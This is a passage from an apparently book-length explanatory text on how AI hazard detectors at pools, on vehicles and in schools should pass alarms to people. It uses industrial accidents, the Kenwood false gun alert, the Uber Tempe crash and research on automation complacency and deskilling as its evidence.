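A warning that part of the pool is "not monitored" is useful only if staff know what to do about it. The manager of the example pool could set these rules:

| What the checks find | What staff see | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Every area in view, no alert | "Monitoring" | Keep scanning the water |
| Glare or swimmers block an area for a few seconds | That area shaded on the map | Look there first |
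| A camera fails | "Not monitored" on its area, with a distinct tone | Send an extra lifeguard there or close the area |
| The heartbeat stops | "Not monitored" on the whole pool | Bring in the number of lifeguards needed without a detector, or clear the water |

Brief interruptions shouldn't trigger a tone, or staff will soon ignore it. A delay of about ten seconds would filter out most splashes and reflections and still leave some time to act.

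Suppose a lifeguard has come to rely on the detector and catches only 30% of submersions unprompted. One of the four cameras then fails, leaving a quarter of the pool uncovered. If nobody knows about the failure, the joint miss rate rises from 18% to 31%. If a warning leads the lifeguard to watch that quarter as carefully as before the detector arrived, without neglecting the rest, the rate is about 24%. The warning prevents about half of the added misses, and an extra lifeguard could prevent more.

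An extra person can also cover a permanent blind spot. After a boy drowned in a shallow, uncrowded pool in New Zealand, a coroner found that a bulkhead had blocked the lifeguard's view. The coroner thought an extra lifeguard at the other end would remove the blind spot (RNZ, 2025).

A moving machine usually responds by slowing down. Suppose a site vehicle takes one second to react to a detected person and then brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. If its camera can detect people 20 metres away, the vehicle can stop in time at speeds up to about 28 km/h. If dust cuts the range to 8 metres, the limit falls to about 15 km/h. If the camera can't detect people at all, the vehicle should stop and wait until somebody can guide it or another safeguard takes over.

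Managers may be tempted to put off repairs because most outages end without an accident. At the example pool, the chance of a life-threatening submersion during an eight-day fault is about 1 in 220, so a manager could leave a camera broken for a week many times before anyone was hurt. The decision to close an area or call in more staff therefore has to follow a rule set in advance rather than the manager's experience of previous faults.

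## Passing alarms to people in time

A rule about clearing the water, like an alarm, protects swimmers only if somebody acts on it soon enough. Four stages have to fit within the time to harm:

detection + notice + decision + action < time to harm

Detection lasts from the start of the hazard until the alert. Notice lasts from the alert until a person becomes aware of it, and decision lasts until that person has found the place it refers to and judged whether the danger is real. Action covers everything after that, such as running, diving or braking.

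### Forty-five seconds at the pool

A supplier might add a 15-second alarm setting to the 20 seconds that the 10:20 rule allows for reaching a swimmer, and promise help within 35 seconds. That sum leaves out notice and decision. It also starts the clock late, because the 15 seconds begin only once the swimmer is lying still. A fuller budget, with assumed times for the missing stages, looks like this:

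| Stage | Swimmer who sinks at once | Swimmer who struggles first |
|---|---|---|
| Struggling | 0 s | 40 s |
| Sinking and coming to rest | 5 s | 5 s |
| Alarm setting | 15 s | 15 s |
| Noticing the alarm and finding the spot | 5 s | 5 s |
| Reaching the swimmer | 20 s | 20 s |
| Total | 45 s | 85 s |

The manager of the example pool wants a rescuer to reach a swimmer within 60 seconds of the swimmer going under. Both rescues take 45 seconds when counted from the final submersion, 15 seconds less than the manager's limit.

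Medical evidence suggests that this target is strict enough. In a 2012 review in the New England Journal of Medicine, Szpilman, Bierens and colleagues put the risk of death or severe brain damage at 10% after up to five minutes underwater, 56% after six to ten minutes and 88% after 11 to 25. Even the 85-second rescue falls early in the lowest-risk group. But that group includes people rescued after 20 seconds and people rescued after nearly five minutes, so the 10% figure can't show how much risk each extra half-minute adds. The swimmer also goes without air until the rescuer has brought them to the surface and, if necessary, started rescue breaths.

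Detection takes 20 of the 45 seconds. The manager could save five seconds by choosing a detector with a shorter alarm setting, but that detector would probably sound more often at children playing on the bottom. Moving the lifeguard's chair might save as much time without adding false alarms.

### A second and a half behind a lorry

A reversing vehicle leaves far less time. Suppose a lorry is backing up at 8 km/h, the driver takes 1.5 seconds to hear a warning and start braking, and the brakes slow the lorry by 4 metres per second squared. The lorry travels about 4 metres in all, 3.3 before the driver starts braking and 0.6 while stopping. If somebody steps out 3 metres behind it, the lorry hits them before the driver starts braking.

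An automatic brake that responds in 0.3 seconds stops the same lorry in about 1.3 metres. A detector that only warns the driver therefore can't protect anyone who appears between 1.3 and 4 metres behind the lorry, however accurate it is. Slowing to 3 km/h would also work, because a warned driver can then stop in about 1.3 metres.

### When the machine should act first

Automatic action is worth having only if it prevents harm that a warned person would not. Suppose an alert has a probability p of being true. Automatic action would prevent the harm in a share a of real cases, and a warned person would prevent it in a share h. If the harm is valued at L and a needless automatic action costs K, the earlier rule for alarm thresholds becomes a rule for when the machine should act first:

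p(a − h)L > (1 − p)K

If people would do just as well, a − h is zero and the machine should leave the decision to them.

For the lorry, assume that a is 0.9 and h is 0.2. If one collision in ten is fatal and preventing a death is worth £2 million, as in the earlier threshold calculation, L is £200,000 and the machine's advantage is worth £140,000. A needless stop that wastes £20 of time is worth risking whenever p is above about 1 in 7,000. In practice, the brake should be less sensitive than that, because a driver whose lorry keeps stopping for traffic cones will look for a way to switch the brake off.

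Other automatic actions are expensive or hard to undo. A car that brakes sharply on a motorway may cause a crash behind it. If a needless stop cost £20,000 on average and the other figures stayed the same, p would have to exceed 1 in 8. When K is high, a person should decide first if there is time to ask. If there isn't, a designer can let the machine act only when a hazard is nearly certain, or change the job by lowering the speed or putting up a barrier.

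An override keeps K small, since a driver who can see that the obstacle is a plastic bag can release the brakes after a moment. It should require a deliberate press, apply only to that stop and leave the detector running. A switch that turns off automatic braking for the whole shift is convenient for the driver, but it removes the protection from everyone who then walks behind the lorry.

Software at a pool can stop the wave machine, close the slides and sound a general alarm, though no machine can lift a swimmer out. These actions cause little disruption and staff can reverse them in seconds, so the software doesn't need permission to take them.

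### Milford Haven

Operators in industrial control rooms have decades of experience with alarms that they have to answer in time, some of it from accidents. On 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales and disrupted several of its units. Liquid built up behind a valve that had stayed shut, and later overfilled a drum on the line to the flare, where the refinery burned off waste gas. A corroded pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

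The Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* reports that the control system had shown the valve as open. Its displays gave operators no overview of the process, staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down, and the number of alarms made their response less effective. HSE's full investigation found that two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds.

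Many of those alarms were presumably true, so this was a different problem from the cry-wolf effect. An operator can't make a decision every 2.4 seconds, and one who tries will spend the time silencing alarms instead of working out why liquid is rising in the drum. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, concludes from the accident that each alarm should have a documented response, and that there should be no more alarms than one operator can monitor. It also recommends that liquid removal start promptly when the level in such a drum becomes critically high.

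### The rules of alarm management

EEMUA 191, a guide from the engineering users' association, first appeared five years after the explosion. An American standard, ISA-18.2, and an international one, IEC 62682, followed. All three are based on the principle that an alarm is a signal an operator has to respond to in good time. Information that requires no action from the operator belongs in a log or on a silent display.

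Under this approach, engineers review every proposed alarm before it goes into service. They write down what causes it, what will happen if nobody responds, what the operator should do and how long the operator has. If they can't name an action, they reject the alarm. They set its priority by the severity of the consequence and the time available. A common guideline is that only about 5% of alarms should have the highest priority. Someone on site is responsible for each alarm and must approve any change to it.

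The standards also limit how often alarms should sound. An average of about one every ten minutes for each operator, or roughly 150 a day, is generally acceptable, and twice that is about the most an operator can manage. More than ten in ten minutes counts as an alarm flood. In the last 11 minutes at Milford Haven, each operator received alarms at more than ten times that rate, even if the two shared them equally.

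Operators may temporarily silence a nuisance alarm, which engineers call shelving. The system should record who shelved it, when and why, show the next shift that it is shelved, and restore it after a set time. Without these precautions, the alarm can easily stay silenced permanently.

### Silenced alarms on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from a well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded, killing 11 people. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) describes several safeguards that the crew had silenced or bypassed. The rig's chief electronics technician testified that the crew routinely set some gas detectors to "inhibited", so that the control panel would register gas but no alarm would sound. He said the rig's managers didn't want false alarms to wake people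 at night (Claims Journal, 2010).

The crew had also bypassed a system that should have cut the electrical power when ventilation safety features failed. The chief electrician had heard that it had been bypassed for five years, and that the same was true across the company's fleet. Seven months before the explosion, auditors found the fire and gas panel in the drilling cabin showing faults that made the system inoperable, and the driller and assistant driller on duty did not know about them.

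Enough detectors were working to send several gas alarms to the bridge, so the silenced ones do not fully explain the explosion. The alarms did not automatically stop the engines, which could ignite gas, or close off the engine rooms' air supply. Someone had to do this by hand, but no one did. The company had given the bridge crew no training or procedure for deciding when to shut down. The U.S. Coast Guard thought that an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions around the engine rooms.

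The designers had a defensible reason to leave the shutdown to people. The rig used engine-driven thrusters to stay above the well, so stopping the engines could let it drift while still attached, which made K high. But the crew then needed a rule, such as "shut down the engines if two detectors register gas", and practice in following it. Nobody had prepared them to make such a drastic decision within minutes.

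The same engines had automatic protection against running too fast. One device was meant to cut off fuel and air at 13% above normal speed, a second to cut off fuel at 15%, and a separate mechanical trip to cut off fuel at 18%. Witnesses still heard the engines race before the explosion. The investigators could not determine why the devices had not prevented this, because the engines had sunk with the rig. Automatic action removes the wait for a human decision, but someone still has to test that it works.

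### What AI alerts can borrow

The requirement that every alarm should have an action suits AI detectors. For each type of alert, the site manager should be able to say who does what, and within how many seconds. A pool alert meets this requirement if it means "the lifeguard nearest the deep end looks at the marked area immediately", but not if it reports "unusual activity" to a screen at reception. The rules for shelving alarms (silencing them temporarily) also apply unchanged. If lifeguards can silence the detector during an inflatable session, the system should restore it when the session ends and record each time it is silenced.

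Set points are harder to transfer to AI detectors. An engineer can set a process alarm's limit from how fast the measured value changes and how long the operator needs to respond. If a tank's level rises by 1% of its height each minute and the operator needs eight minutes to stop the flow, an alarm at 90% leaves two minutes to spare. A detector's score does not show how much time is left. A swimmer who scores 0.9 does not necessarily have fewer seconds left than one who scores 0.6, so only timed tests can establish whether an alert comes soon enough.

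Industrial limits on alarm rates keep operators from being overloaded, but they don't ensure that people keep believing the alarm. ISO 20380's limit of five false alarms a day is one thirtieth of the number of alarms a control-room operator can acceptably receive, so a pool detector could easily meet the industrial limit. But a control-room operator can usually see from the readings that an alarm is real, while a lifeguard may work for years without hearing a true one.

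A tank's high-level alarm can clear itself when the level falls, because the tank is then safer. A pool detector's alert, however, can disappear while a swimmer is still in trouble, because someone else has moved in front of them. The alert should therefore stay active until a person has confirmed that the swimmer is safe.

### An escalation ladder

On the Deepwater Horizon's engines, each stage of protection was meant to act at a higher engine speed than the one before. A pool detector has no measurement that rises with the danger, so its next stage has to depend on how long an alarm has gone unanswered. The 15 spare seconds in the example pool's time budget determine how long the system can wait.

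| Time after the alert | What happens unless someone has confirmed that the swimmer is safe |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The nearest lifeguard hears a tone and sees where to look |
| 5 s | A second lifeguard or the duty manager gets the same alert |
| 10 s | The full alarm sounds, and the wave machine and slides stop |
| 40 s | Reception gets an instruction to call an ambulance |

The alert sounds about 20 seconds after the swimmer goes under, and a responder needs about 25 seconds to notice it and reach the swimmer. If the first lifeguard never reacts, the second arrives after 50 seconds. Someone who responds only to the full alarm arrives after 55 seconds, just inside the target. A longer delay at either stage would make this last responder late.

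The system has to separate acknowledging an alert from cancelling it. A lifeguard who presses "going" tells colleagues that somebody has responded, but may run to the wrong end of the pool. The alert should therefore keep escalating until a lifeguard has looked at the swimmer and pressed "safe". A lifeguard can usually check a false alarm within ten seconds, so most false alarms will never escalate to the full alarm. Lifeguards may start to press "safe" by reflex. The manager can check the log for this, because somebody who regularly cancels alerts within one second probably isn't looking at the swimmer.

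A second responder can make up for a slow first one. Suppose the detector flags 80 of every 100 submersions, but false alarms have made the first lifeguard less responsive, so that he reaches only 64 of those 80 swimmers in time. He misses the other 16 and, as before, 8 of the 20 that the detector doesn't flag, so the joint miss rate is 24%. If a second person reaches 12 of the 16 in time, the rate falls to 12%. But both may be busy during the same crowded session, or each may assume that the other is going. If the second person reaches only 4 of the 16, the rate is 20%. The manager should measure how often the second person responds in time when the first doesn't, by staging hazards in which the first lifeguard has secretly been told to ignore the alarm.

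The reversing lorry's system can warn the driver while a person is more than 4 metres away, because the driver still has time to stop. Closer than that, it should brake first and let the driver decide afterwards whether to continue.

### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

Many systems have a person review the detector's alerts before any serious response, which is sensible when a false alarm can hurt people. An incident outside Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, exposed a weakness in one such system on 20 October 2025. Taki Allen, aged 16, was eating crisps with friends after football practice when Omnilert's gun-detection software, which Antioch High School also used, flagged the crisp bag as a possible gun.

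Omnilert's own staff looked at the image first. A company spokesman told The Baltimore Banner that they "verified" it and forwarded it within seconds because it closely resembled a gun. Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) gives this account of what followed:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
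| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 pm | The first police officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Police pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. On 17 November 2026, he and three friends sued Omnilert, the county and school officials, alleging that police had handcuffed and searched all four. In their complaint, they accuse the officials of having "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts", according to *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026). No court has yet ruled on these claims.

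The reviewers reached the right decision within two minutes, but the principal still passed on the alert 11 minutes later, so the failure was in how the cancellation reached people and what they were supposed to do with it. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Maryland's inspector general for education found that people could overlook the cancellation message if they enlarged the image or watched the video on a phone. The inspector general also found that the school system's procedures allowed staff to pass cancelled alerts to police as if they were still active.

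The principal's role was also unclear. The school system says that principals receive alerts only for awareness. But The Baltimore Banner reported that the system's spokeswoman first said the principal had followed protocol by contacting the school's officer, and then said principals are expected to work with the central security staff. Under the industrial rule, an alert that requires no action from the principal should not be sent to them as an alarm. A principal who sees a picture of an apparent gun at their own school will want to act, even if the policy says the alert is only for awareness.

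Charles County, also in Maryland, sends Omnilert's alerts only to its security team, which contacts principals when it needs help identifying a student. Its security director said the district had had no false positives. He probably meant none that led to a police response, since he also described calling parents about toy weapons. Sending alerts to fewer people makes it less likely that someone will act on one that has been cancelled, but a small team has to be available whenever the cameras are running.

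Kenwood is a weak reason to remove human review. According to Matthews, the monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded to the school system over two years required police. At those rates, 10,000 flagged objects would produce 400 forwarded alerts, fewer than four of which would require police. Sending armed police to all 400 would endanger far more students than it protected. The review also took at most two minutes, compared with the six that police took to arrive after the principal's report.

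*Omnilert Litigation*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, proposes that cancellations go automatically into the police dispatch system. Dispatchers would have to check an alert's status before sending officers, and tell them when a call began with an AI alert. These measures would probably have stopped the response at Kenwood, because the precinct would have seen at 7:17 that reviewers had cancelled the alert at 7:06. A system should also send a link to the live alert instead of a screenshot, because a screenshot doesn't update and people can forward it without the alert's status.

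The organisation also proposes that designated reviewers should have to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. This rule needs an exception for people who have evidence besides the cancelled alert, because reviewers can wrongly cancel a real one. A teacher who has seen a gun in the corridor, for example, should call the police without asking the reviewers.

A pool needs almost the opposite rule, because a needless rescue takes a few minutes and causes some embarrassment, while a wrongly cancelled alarm can lead to a death. If one lifeguard presses "safe" and another still can't see the swimmer moving, the second should be able to restart the alarm with a single press and explain why afterwards.

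## Why people stop watching when a detector watches too

A lifeguard must be looking at the water to restart a wrongly cancelled alarm or rescue a swimmer the detector never flagged. In the earlier calculations for the example pool, the share of unflagged hazards that people catch in time (r) fell from 60% to 30% or even zero. Conscientious people can let this happen without deciding to, as their attention drifts to other work, they come to expect hazards less, they take the detector's silence as a sign of safety, and they lose skills they no longer use.

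### The ironies of automation

Engineers often automate a job because they think people do it badly, then ask the same people to check the machine's work. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out this contradiction in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about chemical plants and similar industries. The operator also keeps whatever the engineers couldn't automate, which may be the hardest part of the job. At the example pool, the lifeguard still has to carry out every rescue and find the 20 swimmers in 100 that the detector can't recognise.

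Bainbridge argued that operators won't monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. An automatic alarm can warn them when something goes wrong, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm itself fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in, just as a lifeguard could tick "pool checked" every 15 minutes without properly looking at the water.

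People who have stopped following events also need time to catch up. Some plant operators came to work 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing before taking control. A lifeguard who starts watching only when the detector breaks down doesn't know which child has been struggling to stay afloat for the last ten minutes.

Some operators prefer to keep working by hand. At one automated plant, managers had to be present during the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. Bainbridge thought such operators valued their skill, partly because it assured them they could take over if they had to. Bainbridge's paper gives arguments and examples, but it doesn't measure how much less people notice when a machine is also monitoring.

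### Attention moves to other tasks

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published two experiments that measured how well people watch for faults when an automatic system monitors for them too. People in a simple flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while the system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. They had to step in when it missed one. For some people, the system caught a constant share of the faults, either 14 of every 16 or 9 of every 16. For others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes.

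In the first experiment, people who also had to handle steering and fuel caught about 82% of the faults that the system missed when its reliability varied, and about 33% when it was constant. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. In another experiment, where watching the gauges was the only task, people caught the faults that the system missed very efficiently, however reliable it was. This suggests that people in the first experiment could see the faults but missed them because they were busy with the other tasks.

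In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey used results like these to develop a general explanation. When several tasks compete for attention, people shift it away from whatever the machine seems to be handling. They found this in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice doesn't fix it. This shift can lead people to miss a hazard when the machine is silent and to accept a wrong recommendation without checking it.

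Eye-tracking supports this account. In a 2005 study by Metzger and Parasuraman, air traffic controllers used an aid that warned of aircraft on conflicting courses. When the aid missed a conflict, the controllers who also missed it had looked at the radar less often than they did without the aid. But eye-tracking doesn't fully measure attention, because people can look straight at a hazard without noticing it, as some lifeguards did in the animated beach scene.

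A detector can add to a pool lifeguard's many tasks, because some detectors have screens to check. In ukactive's survey, 15% of the lifeguards who answered a question about this had changed the 10:20 rule to fit in a detector. Most often, they split the ten-second scan into five seconds for the water and five for the screens. That halves the time a lifeguard spends looking directly at swimmers, even if the lifeguard doesn't intend to rely on the detector.

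### Long watches and rare hazards

Lifeguards lose concentration over time even when they work without a detector. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a clock face for two hours and report the occasional double jump. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than 25% in each later half hour. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

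Bainbridge overstates Mackworth's research in citing it for the claim that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens, which would make monitoring for unlikely faults "humanly impossible". At the end of two hours, Mackworth's observers still caught almost three quarters of the jumps they were watching for. But the difficulty of watching when little happens does explain why adding a detector and leaving a person to wait for its mistakes is a poor plan, since the person then has less to do and still has to stay alert.

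The second problem is the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as they did in the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues mentioned earlier. Searchers who seldom find anything give up sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target.

Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped mammograms showing cancer into radiologists' everyday screening work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists read the same set in a laboratory session where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12%.

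A detector leaves people with even fewer hazards to find for themselves. At the example pool, the lifeguard has to find one every 25 years instead of every five. This may not matter much at a pool, because a lifeguard who expects one emergency in five years may already expect nothing on any given day. The effect is probably larger in places where people used to find hazards every week, such as a busy loading yard.

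### How much silence should reassure

Silence from a working detector is evidence of safety. In the first section's table, one stretch of video in 1,000 contained a hazard, but only about one in 5,000 did among the stretches where the detector stayed silent. A detector with 95% sensitivity would lower that to about one in 20,000.

People therefore have more reason to look away when a detector is better, but this doesn't necessarily cancel the benefit of buying it. If the pool replaced its detector with one that flagged 90% of submersions, and staff still dealt with 95% of those in time, the joint miss rate would fall unless the lifeguard's catch rate for unflagged submersions dropped from 60% to below 25%.

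People go wrong when they take a detector's silence as proof that there is no hazard, or when they rely on its average performance in a place where it is weak. In the busy pool described earlier, the detector missed 35% of submersions, so its silence made a hazard only about three times less likely. In a corner the camera couldn't see, silence wouldn't make a hazard any less likely. A lifeguard couldn't distinguish these cases by the silence alone.

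Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, use the term "AI Omission Trust" for treating the absence of an alert as positive evidence that a patient is safe, regardless of how often the system misses things. They add that the harm is hard to trace because, if an AI system misses a growth on an X-ray and the radiologist then misses it too, the hospital's records show only the radiologist's mistake. They propose the idea without testing it.

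Karraz and Shahin also argue that their concept is separate from automation bias, because a clinician can be made to form an opinion before seeing a recommendation, but nothing prompts them to form one when the detector is silent. This argument is weaker for radiology than they suggest, because a hospital can ask radiologists to record an opinion on every image before it shows them the AI's result, including the images the AI considers normal. The argument is stronger at a pool, where the lifeguard isn't working through a list of cases and has no set moment to make a decision.

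Many researchers use "automation bias" to cover both omission errors, where people fail to act because no alert came, and commission errors, where they follow a wrong alert or recommendation. Only omission errors directly affect r. Many of the best-known medical studies measure commission errors or mix the two, so their numbers don't show how often people miss what the detector has missed.

### Experiments with silent aids

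*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the clearest test of omission errors. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 students took part in a basic flight simulation, and half of them had a computer aid. The aid announced most events that needed a response, but not all of them. All the students had gauges that were always correct, so those with the aid could have noticed every event without it.

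Students without the aid responded to 97% of the events it missed, while students with it responded to only 59%. The comparison is unusually good because both groups faced exactly the same events and differed only in having the aid. *Automation*, a report on this research for NASA, concludes that having an aid, rather than a general tendency to be complacent, caused the omission errors. The report also found that students did modestly better with the aid on the events it handled correctly.

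The experiment measured commission errors separately, using events in which the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted. Students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time. This figure does not measure what people do when an aid is silent.

A drop from 97% to 59% is alarming, but it wouldn't make the pool's detector useless. If the lifeguard's detection rate fell by the same proportion, from 60% to about 36%, the joint miss rate would rise from 12% to 17%, compared with 40% for a lifeguard with no detector. Students at a simulator may also behave differently from lifeguards responsible for real swimmers, although the experts in Parasuraman and Manzey's review were affected too.

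Bernstein and colleagues (2023) found an even larger effect in a pilot study of six radiologists looking for lung cancer on chest X-rays. Without AI, the radiologists missed about 3% of the cancers used to test the effect. When a result they believed came from an AI wrongly called those X-rays normal, they missed 33% if they thought the hospital would keep the result in the patient's file and 27% if they thought the hospital would delete it. Six radiologists are too few for a precise estimate, but the direction of the effect fits Skitka and colleagues' result.

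A "normal" message, like a pool screen that displays "no hazard", is also more reassuring than no message. The radiologists might have looked harder if the AI had marked nothing.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and place each in a standard category of suspicion. A supposed AI system suggested a category each time, and 12 of its suggestions were wrong.

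| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The study had no group that read without suggestions, so some of the drop could come from harder images. It also measured how people respond to specific advice, so a pool manager could use it as a warning about alerts that name the wrong swimmer, but not as an estimate of r.

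The largest of these experiments falls between the two kinds of error. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how worried they were about each patient. They worked with no AI, a predicted chance that the patient would need emergency care, notes highlighting relevant data, or both.

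Participants did 53 to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages describe how well the ratings separated emergencies from other cases, so they can't be converted into a miss rate. But when the AI gave a low figure, participants rated real emergencies as less worrying, including routine ones that they handled easily without it.

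The highlighted data barely helped, even when they contradicted the prediction. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". A different display might have had less influence. Morey and colleagues found that participants couldn't reliably tell when a prediction was wrong, and concluded that the prediction had changed how they thought about the patient. They don't think participants were lazy or had handed the decision to the AI. If they're right, urging people to try harder may achieve little.

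Knowing about AI's weaknesses may not be enough either. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and medical diagnosis, includes a trial in which wrong advice misled doctors trained in AI literacy.

### Better results in breast screening

These experiments show only that people perform badly in the cases that the AI gets wrong. The best evidence from working clinics suggests that people and AI perform well together overall.

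In Sweden's MASAI trial, which Sánchez describes, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and cut the reading work by 44%. The researchers also counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. Many of these are cancers that screening missed, so the count roughly measures what the radiologists and the AI missed together. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be chance, but it doesn't suggest that screening with AI missed more cancers.

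This is somewhat reassuring for a pool manager, but radiologists, unlike lifeguards, have to judge every case. The trial also took place where cancer turns up in about one woman in 200, so radiologists get far more practice at spotting it than lifeguards get at spotting drownings.

Sánchez rates the benefits in this trial as demonstrated, but calls the evidence that relying on AI impairs performance a "signal", meaning it comes from single studies or weaker designs. That seems fair for medicine. The aviation experiments are stronger evidence that attention shifts, though they are decades old and used simulators.

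### Losing the skill to do without

A person may also become worse at finding hazards alone. Researchers can test this in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, because the doctor can work with or without AI that marks possible growths on the screen. In one randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez cites, using the AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%.

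Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI assistance at four Polish centres, both before and after the centres introduced AI. The share of patients in whom the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before (795 examinations) to 22.4% in the three months afterwards (648 examinations).

If a lifeguard's unaided performance fell in the same proportion, from 60% to about 47%, the example pool would be more dangerous during a detector outage than it was before it had one. With the detector working, the joint miss rate would rise only from 12% to about 15%.

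Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop in Poland, but other changes might. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so the patients examined without AI in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. Doctors may also have been busier. Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may have lost the habit of searching carefully rather than the ability to recognise an adenoma, and a habit might return sooner. Following the same doctors for months after withdrawing the AI could show which they had lost.

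The result still fits what Bainbridge expected. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people remember knowledge more easily when they use it often. Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants at the time relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that the next generation wouldn't have those skills. In an editorial with no new data, *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, Vaishya and Vaish (2026) raise the same worry about trainee surgeons, who could become good at checking an answer without learning to produce one.

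Lifeguarding could reach that point quickly, because lifeguards don't stay in the job long. In ukactive's survey, 29% had worked for less than a year and 23% for one to two years. If every pool in a town installed a detector, within a few years most of the town's lifeguards might never have watched a pool without one. But real rescues are so rare that few lifeguards learn to spot drowning from experience, so they may have less skill to lose than a doctor who finds adenomas every week.

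### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Uber employed an operator to sit behind the wheel and take over if the system made a mistake.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her, at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and failed to predict her path. The car warned its operator only a fraction of a second before it hit her. This was a miss by the definition used for the pool, even though the sensors had worked.

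The NTSB found that the operator had spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road, and concluded that she was watching a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed.

Uber had removed other safeguards, cutting the crew of each test car from two people to one and disabling the car maker's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. The company had a camera pointing at the operator but seldom reviewed the recordings. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency among the contributing factors.

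We can't tell from one crash how often operators stop watching. Phones distract people in ordinary cars too, but a driver who looked away for a third of a trip would soon drift out of the lane and get a fright. The test car stayed in its lane, so the operator could look away repeatedly without any sign that this was dangerous. A lifeguard who looks away from a pool with a detector also sees no sign of danger, because almost every day passes without an emergency.

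### What lifeguards say about it

For pools, the evidence is opinion, with no investigation like the NTSB's or experiment like Skitka and colleagues'. ukactive's *Drowning Detection System Research Project*, a summary of the British research, reports over 7,000 survey responses. According to the full report, 6,417 lifeguards answered the question about whether they had worked with a detector, and only 540 had. Most of those who feared that detectors would make lifeguards complacent had therefore never worked with one.

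The 540 were about as likely to say they concentrated less whether or not their detector had alerted them to a casualty. Among the 70 who had received such an alert, 15% said so, compared with 18% of the others. If seeing a detector work made people trust it much more when it was silent, the first figure should be higher, but 70 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

Lifeguards disagreed in their written comments. One wrote, "I don't feel the need to pay as much attention", and another wrote that colleagues had become lazy about normal lifeguarding. A third thought that even the false alarms helped, because they kept lifeguards focused on the pool. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, people whose warning was prone to false alarms also kept checking the gauge when the warning was silent. In ukactive's survey, 64% of those who had used a detector said it gave too many false alarms,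 so few of them can have believed it was perfect.

ukactive also reviewed earlier publications and found warnings that detectors could give lifeguards a false sense of security, but little evidence to support them. This is a reason to measure the effect at pools, and no reason to assume that it is zero. People are poor judges of their own attention, and the survey asked about concentration without testing whether anybody missed a swimmer.

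### When checking less is sensible

Looking less often at something a machine already watches may be the right decision. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued this in *Attention and Complacency* (2000), partly in response to experiments like those of Parasuraman and colleagues. A person with several tasks can't watch everything, so they should look at each thing as often as its risks justify. Even then, they will occasionally miss a fault because they were looking elsewhere. A missed fault therefore doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often.

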